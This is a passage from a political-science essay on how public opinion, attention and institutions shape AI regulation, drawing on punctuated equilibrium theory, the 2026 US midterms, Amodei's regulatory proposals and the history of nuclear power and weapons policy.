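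People outside the United States share this worry. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and inequality. In Britain, the share who named employment as an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% two years later, while the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI also rose. However, the Office for National Statistics' employment question does not mention AI, and a weak labour market would worry people regardless of AI.

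The explanation is less convincing when the polls are split by age. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. But among those aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while concern fell from 56% to 47%.

In Britain, 49% of people aged 30 to 49 thought AI could put their job at risk, compared with 4% of those aged 70 and over. Yet the ONS found that the share who saw more risks than benefits did not differ by age group. Younger adults were also much more likely to think AI would benefit them, which may have offset their fears about work.

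Annenberg's figures are the strongest evidence against the idea that fear for one's own job drives demand for regulation, because they measure that demand directly. In early 2026, 44% of Americans aged 30 to 49 worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, and 57% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Among those aged 65 and over, only 8% had that worry, since most had stopped working, but 73% said the government had done too little. By the summer the gap had narrowed, to 64% of the younger group and 70% of the older. Retired people can worry about their grandchildren's jobs, but they were less likely than people in their thirties and forties to expect AI to harm employment.

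"Regulation" can also mean protecting jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize protecting American workers, and as many thought it should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Someone who says the government has done too little may be thinking of layoffs, which Biden's order did very little to prevent. Neither the order nor its repeal changed the policy that person cared about, so the thermostatic model would not predict a change in their opinion.

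Jobs and capability are overlapping explanations. People expect AI to take jobs because they think it can do the work, or soon will be able to.

### The number of readings

Wlezien had 15 yearly readings on defence spending, and appropriations rose and fell enough to give the public many chances to react. Pew has six readings on AI, and only the one from August 2024 falls within the fifteen months when Biden's order was in force.

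A model explaining Pew's six figures by policy, AI capability, the president's party and worry about jobs would need to estimate five numbers, one for each explanation and one for the starting level. It could closely fit almost any six figures, including invented ones. Only four of Pew's figures cover the years since 2023, fewer than the five numbers to estimate.

More polls of the same kind would only partly help to separate the explanations, because the factors behind them changed at about the same time. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office. Over the following year and a half, AI became much more capable and fear for jobs grew. A rise in demand for regulation after January 2025 would have fitted all four explanations.

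Real effects could also be too small for surveys to detect. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so two of its surveys have to differ by about 2.5 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. If opinion on AI moved at the 0.4 points a year that Coggins and colleagues found for regulating business, it would take about six years to change enough for Pew to detect reliably, which is longer than a presidential term.

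Surveys that re-interview the same people can detect smaller changes. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 rounds, and the share of them who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). That interval is narrower than the one from comparing the two full samples, but it still includes zero. If Annenberg keeps asking these people and Congress passes an AI law, comparing their answers before and after the law would be the first direct test of the thermostatic model on AI.

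## Punctuated equilibrium and AI policy

American concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, while federal policy moved towards regulation under Biden and away from it under Trump. Changes in opinion therefore explain little of what the government did. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained policy by who pays attention to an issue, how they understand it and which institution has the power to decide.

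### How a settled policy breaks up

A national government deals with thousands of issues and leaves nearly all of them to small groups of specialists, such as the officials in one agency, the members of one legislative committee and the companies they oversee. Baumgartner and Jones call such a group a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), a monopoly needs an institution in charge and a policy image that supports what it does. A policy image mixes facts with emotional appeal, and the most useful ones are simple and connect to widely held values such as progress or national security.

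In a hypothetical country, the fisheries ministry and the boat owners set the rules for fishing. Most people there think of fishing as feeding the nation and supporting coastal towns. When a few biologists complain that the nets drown dolphins, the ministry makes a small change to the nets and the complaints die down. This is negative feedback, in which small adjustments reduce the pressure for larger ones.

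Then television shows film of drowning dolphins. The nets haven't changed, but many people now see fishing as cruelty to animals. The parliament's environment committee, which never had a say in fishing, holds a hearing. Campaigners who lost at the ministry have found a new policy venue, another institution with authority to decide. Its members have different interests, so they may accept an argument that the ministry rejected.

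News coverage of the hearing draws in more politicians, whose speeches make more news. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely. Within a year parliament bans the nets and creates a wildlife agency with power over the fleet. The public soon loses interest, but the agency stays, and policy enters another long stable period under the new rules.

American crime policy changed in this way in the late 1960s, when crime was rising and riots had broken out in many cities. Newspaper stories about crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who called it the most important problem all peaked together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then went separate ways and the specialists took over again. Baumgartner and colleagues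 could not say which of the three had started the surge, because each fed the others. (The American nuclear power industry lost its policy monopoly after an image of danger displaced one of economic progress.)

The American system has an unusual number of venues, including two chambers of Congress, the presidency, the courts and fifty states. Any of them can block a change, so most policies are hard to alter. But campaigners who fail in one venue can try another, and once several institutions want to act, the old specialists can quickly lose control of the policy. A large change requires an issue to reach the top of the agenda, but even then opponents can weaken or defeat a bill.

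### Limited attention and friction

Jones and Baumgartner later tried to explain why stable periods end in jumps instead of steady adjustment. They started from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and attention. Specialists can work on thousands of issues at once, but a president or legislature can deal with only a few major ones.

A politician can also reverse a decision without changing what they want. Suppose a minister cares about both economic growth and AI safety. In a year when every briefing is about foreign competitors, the minister mostly thinks about growth and approves a powerful new system. The next year's briefings are about AI hacking into hospitals, and the minister blocks a similar system. Jones argued that many sudden policy reversals come from such shifts in attention.

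Friction is whatever makes it hard for a government to turn information into a decision. Some of the difficulty is mental, because officials must notice a problem, make sense of it and think of a response. The rest comes from rules, such as the need for both chambers of Congress and the president to agree. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare the effect of friction to an earthquake. Two plates of rock press against each other for decades while friction holds them in place, then slip all at once, without needing any extra push that day.

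The same thing can happen in a legislature. Suppose a problem worsens by one point a year and the legislature acts only when policy has fallen eight points behind. Policy then stays the same for seven years and moves eight points in the eighth. Reporters will probably credit whatever scandal happened that year, although a worse scandal in the third year might have had no effect.

This explains why there should be many tiny changes and a few very large ones. Moderate changes should be rare partly because passing even a minor law takes a lot of effort. Agencies can make small adjustments without a vote, and politicians who have assembled a majority have reason to use it for something substantial.

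The amount of pressure a government can ignore also varies. A war or recession makes it harder for another issue to get attention, while a related priority can make it easier, as the "war on terror" did for many security measures. So nobody can calculate how many AI incidents it would take to make Congress act.

### Budgets and kurtosis

If governments responded to every problem in proportion to its severity, their policy changes should form a bell curve. Thousands of mostly unrelated problems get better or worse each year, and the sum of many independent changes tends to follow that distribution. A taller peak and longer tails would suggest that governments ignore most changes and overreact to a few.

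Statisticians measure this with kurtosis. To calculate it, they take each value's distance from the average, raise it to the fourth power, find the mean, and divide by the square of the variance:

K = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Suppose two countries each have 50 spending programmes. In the first, half the programmes grow by 2% and half shrink by 2%. In the second, 48 stay the same, one grows by 10% and one shrinks by 10%. Both countries have an average change of zero and a variance of 4. But the mean fourth power of the changes is 16 in the first country and 400 in the second. Dividing by the square of the variance gives a kurtosis of 1 for the first and 25 for the second, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

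Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, adjusting for inflation and for changes in how the government defined each category. Most yearly changes were very small. Compared with a bell curve, moderate changes were rarer and extreme ones, including increases of over 160%, were far more common. Older theories of budgeting focused on the small changes and treated the large ones as exceptions with outside causes.

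The 2009 study extended the test to 32 datasets on elections, news, legislatures and budgets in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. The kurtosis of 3,106 yearly changes in American spending categories was 66. Since a single extreme value can distort this figure, the researchers preferred a related measure, L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a bell curve.

| American data | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
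| Bills introduced in the House | 0.21 |
| Presidential election results | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | 0.25 |
| Laws | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.28 |
| House hearings | 0.33 |
| Spending by category | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending | 0.54 |

None of the 32 sets formed a bell curve. Budgets were the most extreme in all three countries, with values of 0.43 and 0.49 in Denmark and 0.64 in Belgium. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones and colleagues, 2009) found the same shape in the budgets of many Western democracies, though local governments had fewer extreme changes. This is strong evidence that public spending changes in jumps.

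The evidence that friction causes the jumps is weaker. Baumgartner and colleagues predicted that L-kurtosis would rise from inputs, such as elections and news, through legislative activity to budgets. In the American data, inputs and legislative activity both average 0.26, and only budgets are clearly higher. Laws are no more punctuated than presidential election results, although passing a law is far harder than voting. In Denmark and Belgium, legislative activity averages somewhat higher than inputs, as predicted.

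The measure of laws is also a poor guide to their effects, because it tracks each topic's share of the laws that Congress passes. A law that transforms an industry counts the same as one that extends a deadline. Newspaper coverage is punctuated even though an editor can change subject overnight, so the researchers suspected that imitation causes some of the jumps. Journalists and politicians may take up an issue because others have.

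### Five images of AI

In 2023 there was hardly any AI policy, so there was no old policy monopoly to break up. Companies made most of the important decisions, helped by a favourable image of innovation. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), a study of the language of American AI policy, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent.

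The risk of extinction was prominent in 2023, when scientists and chief executives signed a public statement about it. By the middle of 2025, the race with China was the dominant concern about AI in Congress, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), written by an analyst who had testified at three hearings. American Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI* also describes the Trump administration's executive actions that year as treating AI as a strategic priority for American competitiveness. By the 2026 election campaign, candidates were talking about jobs, children and the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

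Each image tends to involve different institutions and favour different policies.

| Image of AI | Institutions it tends to involve | Policies it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Testing institutes, security agencies, summits | Safety tests, limits on the most powerful models |
| Race with China | Commerce and defence departments | Export controls on chips, faster construction |
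| Jobs | Labour ministries, unions, tax committees | Retraining, protection from layoffs |
| Children | State attorneys general, courts, schools | Age limits and rules for chatbots |
| Data centres | Local councils, utility regulators, ballot measures | Construction bans, higher electricity charges |

The images with the widest appeal have the least to do with catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, while those about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the first summit, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories linked suicides to chatbots. Responses to a message are only a rough guide to whether people would campaign or change their vote, but the searches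 are evidence of actual behaviour and support the same conclusion.

The involvement of parents and unions in AI policy could both help and hinder efforts to prevent a catastrophe. They can bring votes and legislators that AI safety researchers lack, and a law passed to protect children could create an agency that later takes on other risks. But Congress could also pass a popular law about chatbots and teenagers, consider AI dealt with and move on, even though the company with the safest chatbot for children could still be training a model that nobody can control.

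Data centres are an exception because restricting them could slow AI whatever the voters' reasons. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published by the AI newsletter *Transformer*, reports that more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed in November 2026. The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American capacity. Companies could still build in other states or abroad, and a smaller supply of computing power does not make any particular model safer.

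### From the White House to the states and Brussels

The White House is the fastest venue for policy change because an executive order needs only one signature. Biden issued an order on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, but Trump was able to revoke it just as easily. A policy change made this way is more likely to last if it creates an agency.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president, but it has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the American law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the institute's mission has changed and whether cuts and new leadership have reduced its independence. Downs was right that organizations outlast the alarm that created them, but a government can still change an organization's purpose.

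Congress has discussed AI much more than it has legislated on it. In *Making AI policy*, a podcast for the Niskanen Center, Grossmann describes research by Heonuk Ha that found a boom in congressional AI bills. Yet Congress passed no major AI law in 2025, according to American Action Forum. The friction account predicts this pattern, since bills are easy to introduce.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress may take to act (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that safety advocates, including his company, had mostly asked for modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips because nothing more had seemed possible. Some of those measures were meant to prepare for a faster reaction later. This strategy makes sense if legislation comes in rare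 bursts, because a legislature in a hurry usually takes up existing proposals.

Supporters of regulation did better in the states, especially California. Its opponents then went to Congress for a freeze on state laws and, after the Senate rejected it, to the president and the courts. Both sides were looking for the institution most likely to side with them, a practice political scientists call venue shopping. Virginie Guiraudon found that when campaigners for immigrants' rights won cases in national courts in Europe, their opponents went to the European Union and blunted those victories.

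Brussels was the venue where supporters of regulation got their most comprehensive law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field were thinking about AI. After ChatGPT's release, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. They could act on their new concern by amending a proposal already moving through the EU institutions, whereas Congress would have had to start from nothing.

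### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits are also a venue, but a weak one because their declarations are not binding. The declarations are better evidence of how governments want to be seen to understand AI than of what they will do.

| Summit | Declared purpose | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Understand and manage the risks of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
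| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread the benefits of AI more widely | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The New Delhi summit had "impact" in its title, and its declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation, with security as one theme among several.

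The number of signatories roughly tripled while the emphasis on catastrophic risk declined. This is partly because the organizers invited more countries. A government with no advanced AI company also has good reason to care more about getting access to the technology than about controlling it, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence of support for limits on AI. An American signature in 2026 after a refusal in 2025 could reflect a more agreeable text as easily as a change of priorities.

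Refusals to sign can also be misleading, because counting only signatures would group Britain with the United States even though their objections in Paris differed. The US government objected to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the statement said too little about national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

An international agreement with real limits would face more friction than any domestic law because each country has its own threshold for action. If two governments were each ready to act in one year out of ten, independently of each other, both would be ready in only one year out of a hundred. In practice, a frightening incident or a new idea can spread across borders, which makes both governments more likely to be ready at the same time. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on global disease control in which new treatments spread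 between countries in concentrated bursts. But the United States and China could also react to the same incident in opposite ways, for example if each blamed the other.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races apparently undecided. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

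Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit Hashim's view better, since very few voters had called AI their top issue. AI could still have mattered indirectly. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that it touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy.

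In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the election put new people in charge of an important venue. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will control its committees and be able to subpoena documents and testimony. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with questions about how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) describes a swing from a brief period of deregulation towards more oversight.

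Much of this scrutiny will probably have little to do with catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, expects four issues to drive the coming investigations: affordability, civil liberties, corruption and national security. It expects AI and data centres to come up in many of them (*What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027*, 2026). In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) group the investigations lawmakers have announced into categories such as chips, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. AI safety has no category of its own, though it could fall under "AI companies and policy". Both law firms sell help with congressional investigations, so they have a reason to predict many.

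Legislation is harder to predict. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. It would be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and would override fewer state laws. Hashim also reports that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did badly in the election while those that favour safety did well, so legislators have less reason to fear the industry's money.

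Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the rule that lets a minority block a vote. With 55 seats, Democrats would need five Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, which means about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim argues that the defeat might persuade Trump to sign a bill he would have refused a year earlier. That is possible, but the forecast then depends on how Trump reacts to losing.

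The Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin and colleagues call the election a "paradigm-shifting moment" for AI policy, but expect the party to divide because so many different kinds of Democrats won. A senator from a state that wants data centres for jobs and a senator whose voters have just banned them can both support "oversight of AI" in a speech, but they will find it harder to agree on a law.

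### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei gave Congress a plan that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

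David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Expensive safety rules can protect a large company from smaller competitors that cannot afford to follow them, and an agency that relies on the industry for expertise may come to see problems as the industry does.

People who want more regulation raised a related objection. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A leading company may benefit from a rule that slows everyone down.

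Both objections identify a real conflict of interest, but neither shows that the rules would fail to reduce risk. Some of the proposals would also hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which could otherwise use that model to get further ahead. The conflict matters more for who carries out the tests. Government-employed evaluators who can publish findings that a company dislikes would be harder to capture than evaluators whose salaries depend on the company. Without such independence, a law meant to end the companies' control over AI policy could leave them with an officially approved policy monopoly.

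### Whether a punctuation has happened

By December 2026, the United States had not had a punctuation in federal policy on catastrophic AI risk. As in 2022, no federal law required government approval before a company trained or released a powerful model. Biden's order was a quick response to a surge of attention, but it mainly required reports, and a president could cancel it. Trump's turn in 2025 changed the image of AI more than the rules, since there were few rules to remove.

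The EU's AI Act is a stronger candidate for a punctuation. In 2022 the EU had no general law on AI, and two years later it had one that covered 27 countries, with new offices to enforce it. But the act took more than three years to pass, and the EU has since postponed many of its most demanding duties. Whether it counts as a punctuation depends on whether one measures the statute's contents or what companies have had to do so far.

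Conditions in late 2026 resemble those before the 1968 crime law in some respects. In both periods, press coverage had grown and Congress was preparing hearings. But the share of Americans who named crime as the most important problem had also surged before the 1968 law, and there has been no similar surge for AI. Baumgartner and Jones do not require press coverage, hearings and public concern all to surge before a major policy change, and specialists have pushed through large changes that most voters never noticed. Still, legislators who face a presidential veto would find it easier to win Republican votes if more voters cared about AI.

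The AI policy record is too small to test the model itself. Baumgartner and colleagues used thousands of changes across whole governments to show that large jumps were more common than a normal distribution predicts. AI policy has produced perhaps a dozen notable acts in four years, so any kurtosis calculated from them would depend almost entirely on how one scored the AI Act.

### Neither date nor direction

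The main weakness of punctuated equilibrium as a forecasting tool is that it predicts how large changes will be across many issues, but not when a particular change will occur or which way it will go. Baumgartner and colleagues expect a punctuation to be under way somewhere in government almost all the time, but write that nobody can foresee the timing or outcome of a particular one. They also admit that the theory became vaguer as researchers applied it to more subjects.

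British evidence suggests that elections are a poor guide to when government priorities will shift sharply, even though they bring in people with new priorities. Peter John and Will Jennings studied the Queen's Speech, in which British governments set out their plans for the coming year, and found that only six of the 27 largest shifts in priorities came in the first year of a new government. If a new government took office every four or five years, we would expect about six by chance. The American midterms may still matter more for AI than a typical British election, but a new majority alone is a weak reason to expect a large change in 2027.

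Punctuations are also easy to explain after the fact, because once a policy has changed, a researcher can nearly always find a new image and a new venue in the preceding years. Between 2023 and 2026, AI had five competing images and at least as many venues without a large change in federal law, so having several images and venues cannot be enough to cause one. A fair test would have to define a change of image in advance, for instance as a certain share of hearings that treat AI mainly as a safety problem, and then count how often policy changed afterward.

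A policy jump can also reduce regulation. The freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have removed more regulation in a single vote than Congress had ever added. Supporters of a federal safety law could accept a similar freeze in exchange for Republican votes. If the federal rules were weak, the country could end up with less regulation than before, even though Congress had acted because of alarm about AI.

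The same incident could lead to stricter or looser AI regulation, depending on which image of AI people already have in mind. Suppose an AI system shuts down part of the electricity grid. If legislators see an AI that its makers could not control, they may require government approval for new models. If they see a Chinese attack, they may instead give American companies money, land and exemptions from safety rules to build better defences. Either response would be large and sudden enough to fit Baumgartner and Jones's model.

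## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons rely on the same physics, but Americans argued about them at different times and different institutions controlled them. Nuclear power is a civilian industry that lost its protection from outside critics. Nuclear weapons are the closer comparison for an international AI agreement, because limiting them required a rival state's consent.

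### How the nuclear power industry lost its protection

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Most people associated the technology with progress. Baumgartner and Jones recall that in 1955 Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter" (*The Politics of Disequilibrium*, 1991, the proposal for their 1993 book). Victor Gilinsky, a former regulator, remembers officials who really believed major accidents were essentially impossible (Retro Report, *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them*).

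Baumgartner and Jones coded the tone of articles listed in an index of American magazines and compared it with congressional hearings, regulation and the industry's fortunes. Coverage turned mostly negative around the end of the 1960s, about a decade before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Congress also held more hearings, and the Cato Institute's 1983 article *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* describes the hearings as increasingly critical.

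| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1971 | A federal court tells the commission to weigh environmental damage before it licenses reactors |
| 1973–74 | Utilities order close to 40 reactors a year |
| 1975 | The commission closes and separate agencies take over regulation and promotion; orders fall to four |
| 1976 | California bars new reactors until the country has a way to dispose of the waste |
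| 1977 | Congress abolishes the joint committee and divides its work among others |
| 1978 | Utilities order two reactors, the last for decades |
| 1979 | The accident at Three Mile Island |

So by the time of the accident, opponents had already found new venues in the courts, the states and other committees of Congress. The industry's success also helped them, because more reactors meant more towns with a reason to object. The boom in reactor orders came at almost the same time as the rise of environmentalism, according to a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975.

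The image of nuclear power changed among journalists and many officials before the accident at Three Mile Island, but largely afterwards among the public. *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power* dates the change in public opinion to the mid-1970s, but in July 1977 a New York Times/CBS poll still found that 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. Approval fell to 46% just after the accident. People also became less willing to have a plant in their own community. In 1971, 58% were willing, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). After the accident, 38% were willing and 56% unwilling, according to *Nuclear Power*, a 1979 magazine article.

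The main alternative explanation is economic. Building costs rose during the 1970s and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, which would have reduced orders even if nuclear power had been popular. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The two explanations overlap, since stricter rules and lawsuits delayed construction and made it more expensive, but weaker demand gave utilities a reason to cancel reactors regardless of nuclear power's image.

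Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear power regulation. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that between 50% and 75% of respondents in three early national polls, depending on the wording, rejected the idea that it was a freak occurrence.

France kept building reactors through all of this and eventually got more than 75% of its electricity from them, while the American share never went much above 20%. Grossman notes in *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* that accidents and energy price shocks have affected nuclear policy differently even in neighbouring countries. In the punctuated equilibrium model, a shock may, but need not, push an issue up the agenda, so the model allows for these differences, and neither the French nor the American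 outcome could have counted against it.

### What Baumgartner and Jones could have predicted

Baumgartner and Jones developed their model in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after the nuclear industry had fallen, and nuclear power was one of the eight issues they built it from. The model therefore did not predict that fall. They described the planned book as being about how powerful economic interests can be defeated, and named the nuclear, pesticide and smoking industries. Those cases are useful for working out how a defeat happens, but they can't show how often an industry with a worsening image survives.

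Later researchers have tested the model on more nuclear data. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* links large changes in the American nuclear energy budget to attention from Congress and the president. This is a more demanding test than an account of a single collapse, because it covers the timing of changes as well as their size. It is still an analysis of past budgets, though, and the paper's title describes the nuclear case as a "proof of concept".

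The recovery of support is a better test because it came after the model was proposed. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who favour nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing, and in 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to go faster still. Supporters now talk about clean power and electricity for data centres, so the industry has a new favourable image.

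Baumgartner and Jones expected institutions to keep a change in place after the public lost interest, and this was fairly accurate. The separate safety regulator has survived for half a century despite attempts to weaken it. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident led to more rules and stricter enforcement, and how a Republican Congress targeted the regulator in the 1990s.

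The recovery fits less well with the idea that a bad image kept reactors from being built. Support had already reached 62% in 2010, but most of the reactors that utilities were planning then were never started, largely because natural gas was cheap and reactors were expensive. The two that did open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, were years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. A better image may be enough to change the rules, but new reactors would still need funding.

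### Nuclear weapons and public attention, 1954–1979

American fear of nuclear weapons rose in the 1950s, when people could see and measure the effects of testing. The 1954 hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Campaigners formed the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. In 1959, radioactive strontium-90 from the tests began to show up in wheat and milk, and by late that year 77% of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to testing. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the government prepared a civil defence booklet and distributed 35 million copies.

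Public attention to nuclear weapons then almost vanished. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of the years 1963 to 1980, starts with the Senate's approval in September 1963 of a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war, "especially nuclear war", as the country's most urgent problem. The figure was 16% in 1965, and in 1969 only 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war while 63% mentioned Vietnam.

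(The drop from 64% to 2% is partly a matter of categories. The first figure covers war in general, and a person who was worried about war in 1969 would naturally have said Vietnam.)

Some people blamed the silence on "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for deadening one's feelings about a threat too terrible to face. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors. Boyer thought both had some influence but that neither could explain the timing, because the bomb was just as terrible in 1959 and the contractors were already rich. The same reasoning applies to any account of rising and falling attention, since something that stays the same can't fully explain a change.

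Boyer gave five reasons of his own:

- Treaties and better relations with the Soviet Union made war seem less likely.
- Testing went underground, so the weapons disappeared from the news and from the milk.
- Officials advertised the peaceful atom, with its promise of cheap power and medical wonders.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence suggested that the weapons would prevent their own use.
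- The Vietnam War took over the news and the peace movement, and the student radicals of the 1960s had little interest in SANE's style of politics.

The arms race did not slow down to match. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both countries kept improving their missiles. Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but an arms control disaster.

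Boyer wasn't testing any of the three models, and two of them did not yet exist. But the history fits the thermostat model awkwardly. The test ban worked partly like the mayor's announcement of food inspectors whom the city never hired. It reduced fallout but only appeared to make progress on the weapons, and public demand for arms control fell as though it had done both.

The decline also looks like Downs's cycle, but its causes were very different. Downs thought people lose interest when they learn what they would have to give up for a solution. The Americans Boyer describes lost interest because they thought they were getting a solution, and because the Vietnam War, with its television pictures and draft, drew attention away from the bomb. Hilgartner and Bosk's model of competition between issues explains the war's effect better than Downs does. It would also lead one to expect the issue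 to return when the war ended, as it did. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the revival of the late 1970s partly to the end of the war, which freed peace groups to work on nuclear weapons again, and partly to worsening relations with the Soviet Union and new fears about contamination from nuclear power plants.

### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Forsberg had once worked as a typist at a peace research institute. She learned there that talks on a complete test ban had stalled because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three, and she wondered why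 they hadn't settled on five.

The nuclear freeze proposal was simple enough for town meetings to vote on, and hundreds of them did. In most polls around seven in ten Americans supported it, though support dropped sharply when pollsters added that it might leave the Soviet Union ahead. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that had one on the ballot.

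Congress was slower to act. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after adding so many conditions that both sides claimed to have won. Later that month the House also voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that the freeze would have stopped. Legislators could vote for both measures and so appeal to both supporters and opponents of the freeze. The freeze resolution had no legal force, and the Senate set it aside in October.

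In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas. Viewers thought about nuclear war more afterwards, but national polls showed little change in what Americans wanted their government to do. Most already thought a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so they learned little from the film. Its most important viewer may have been President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed.

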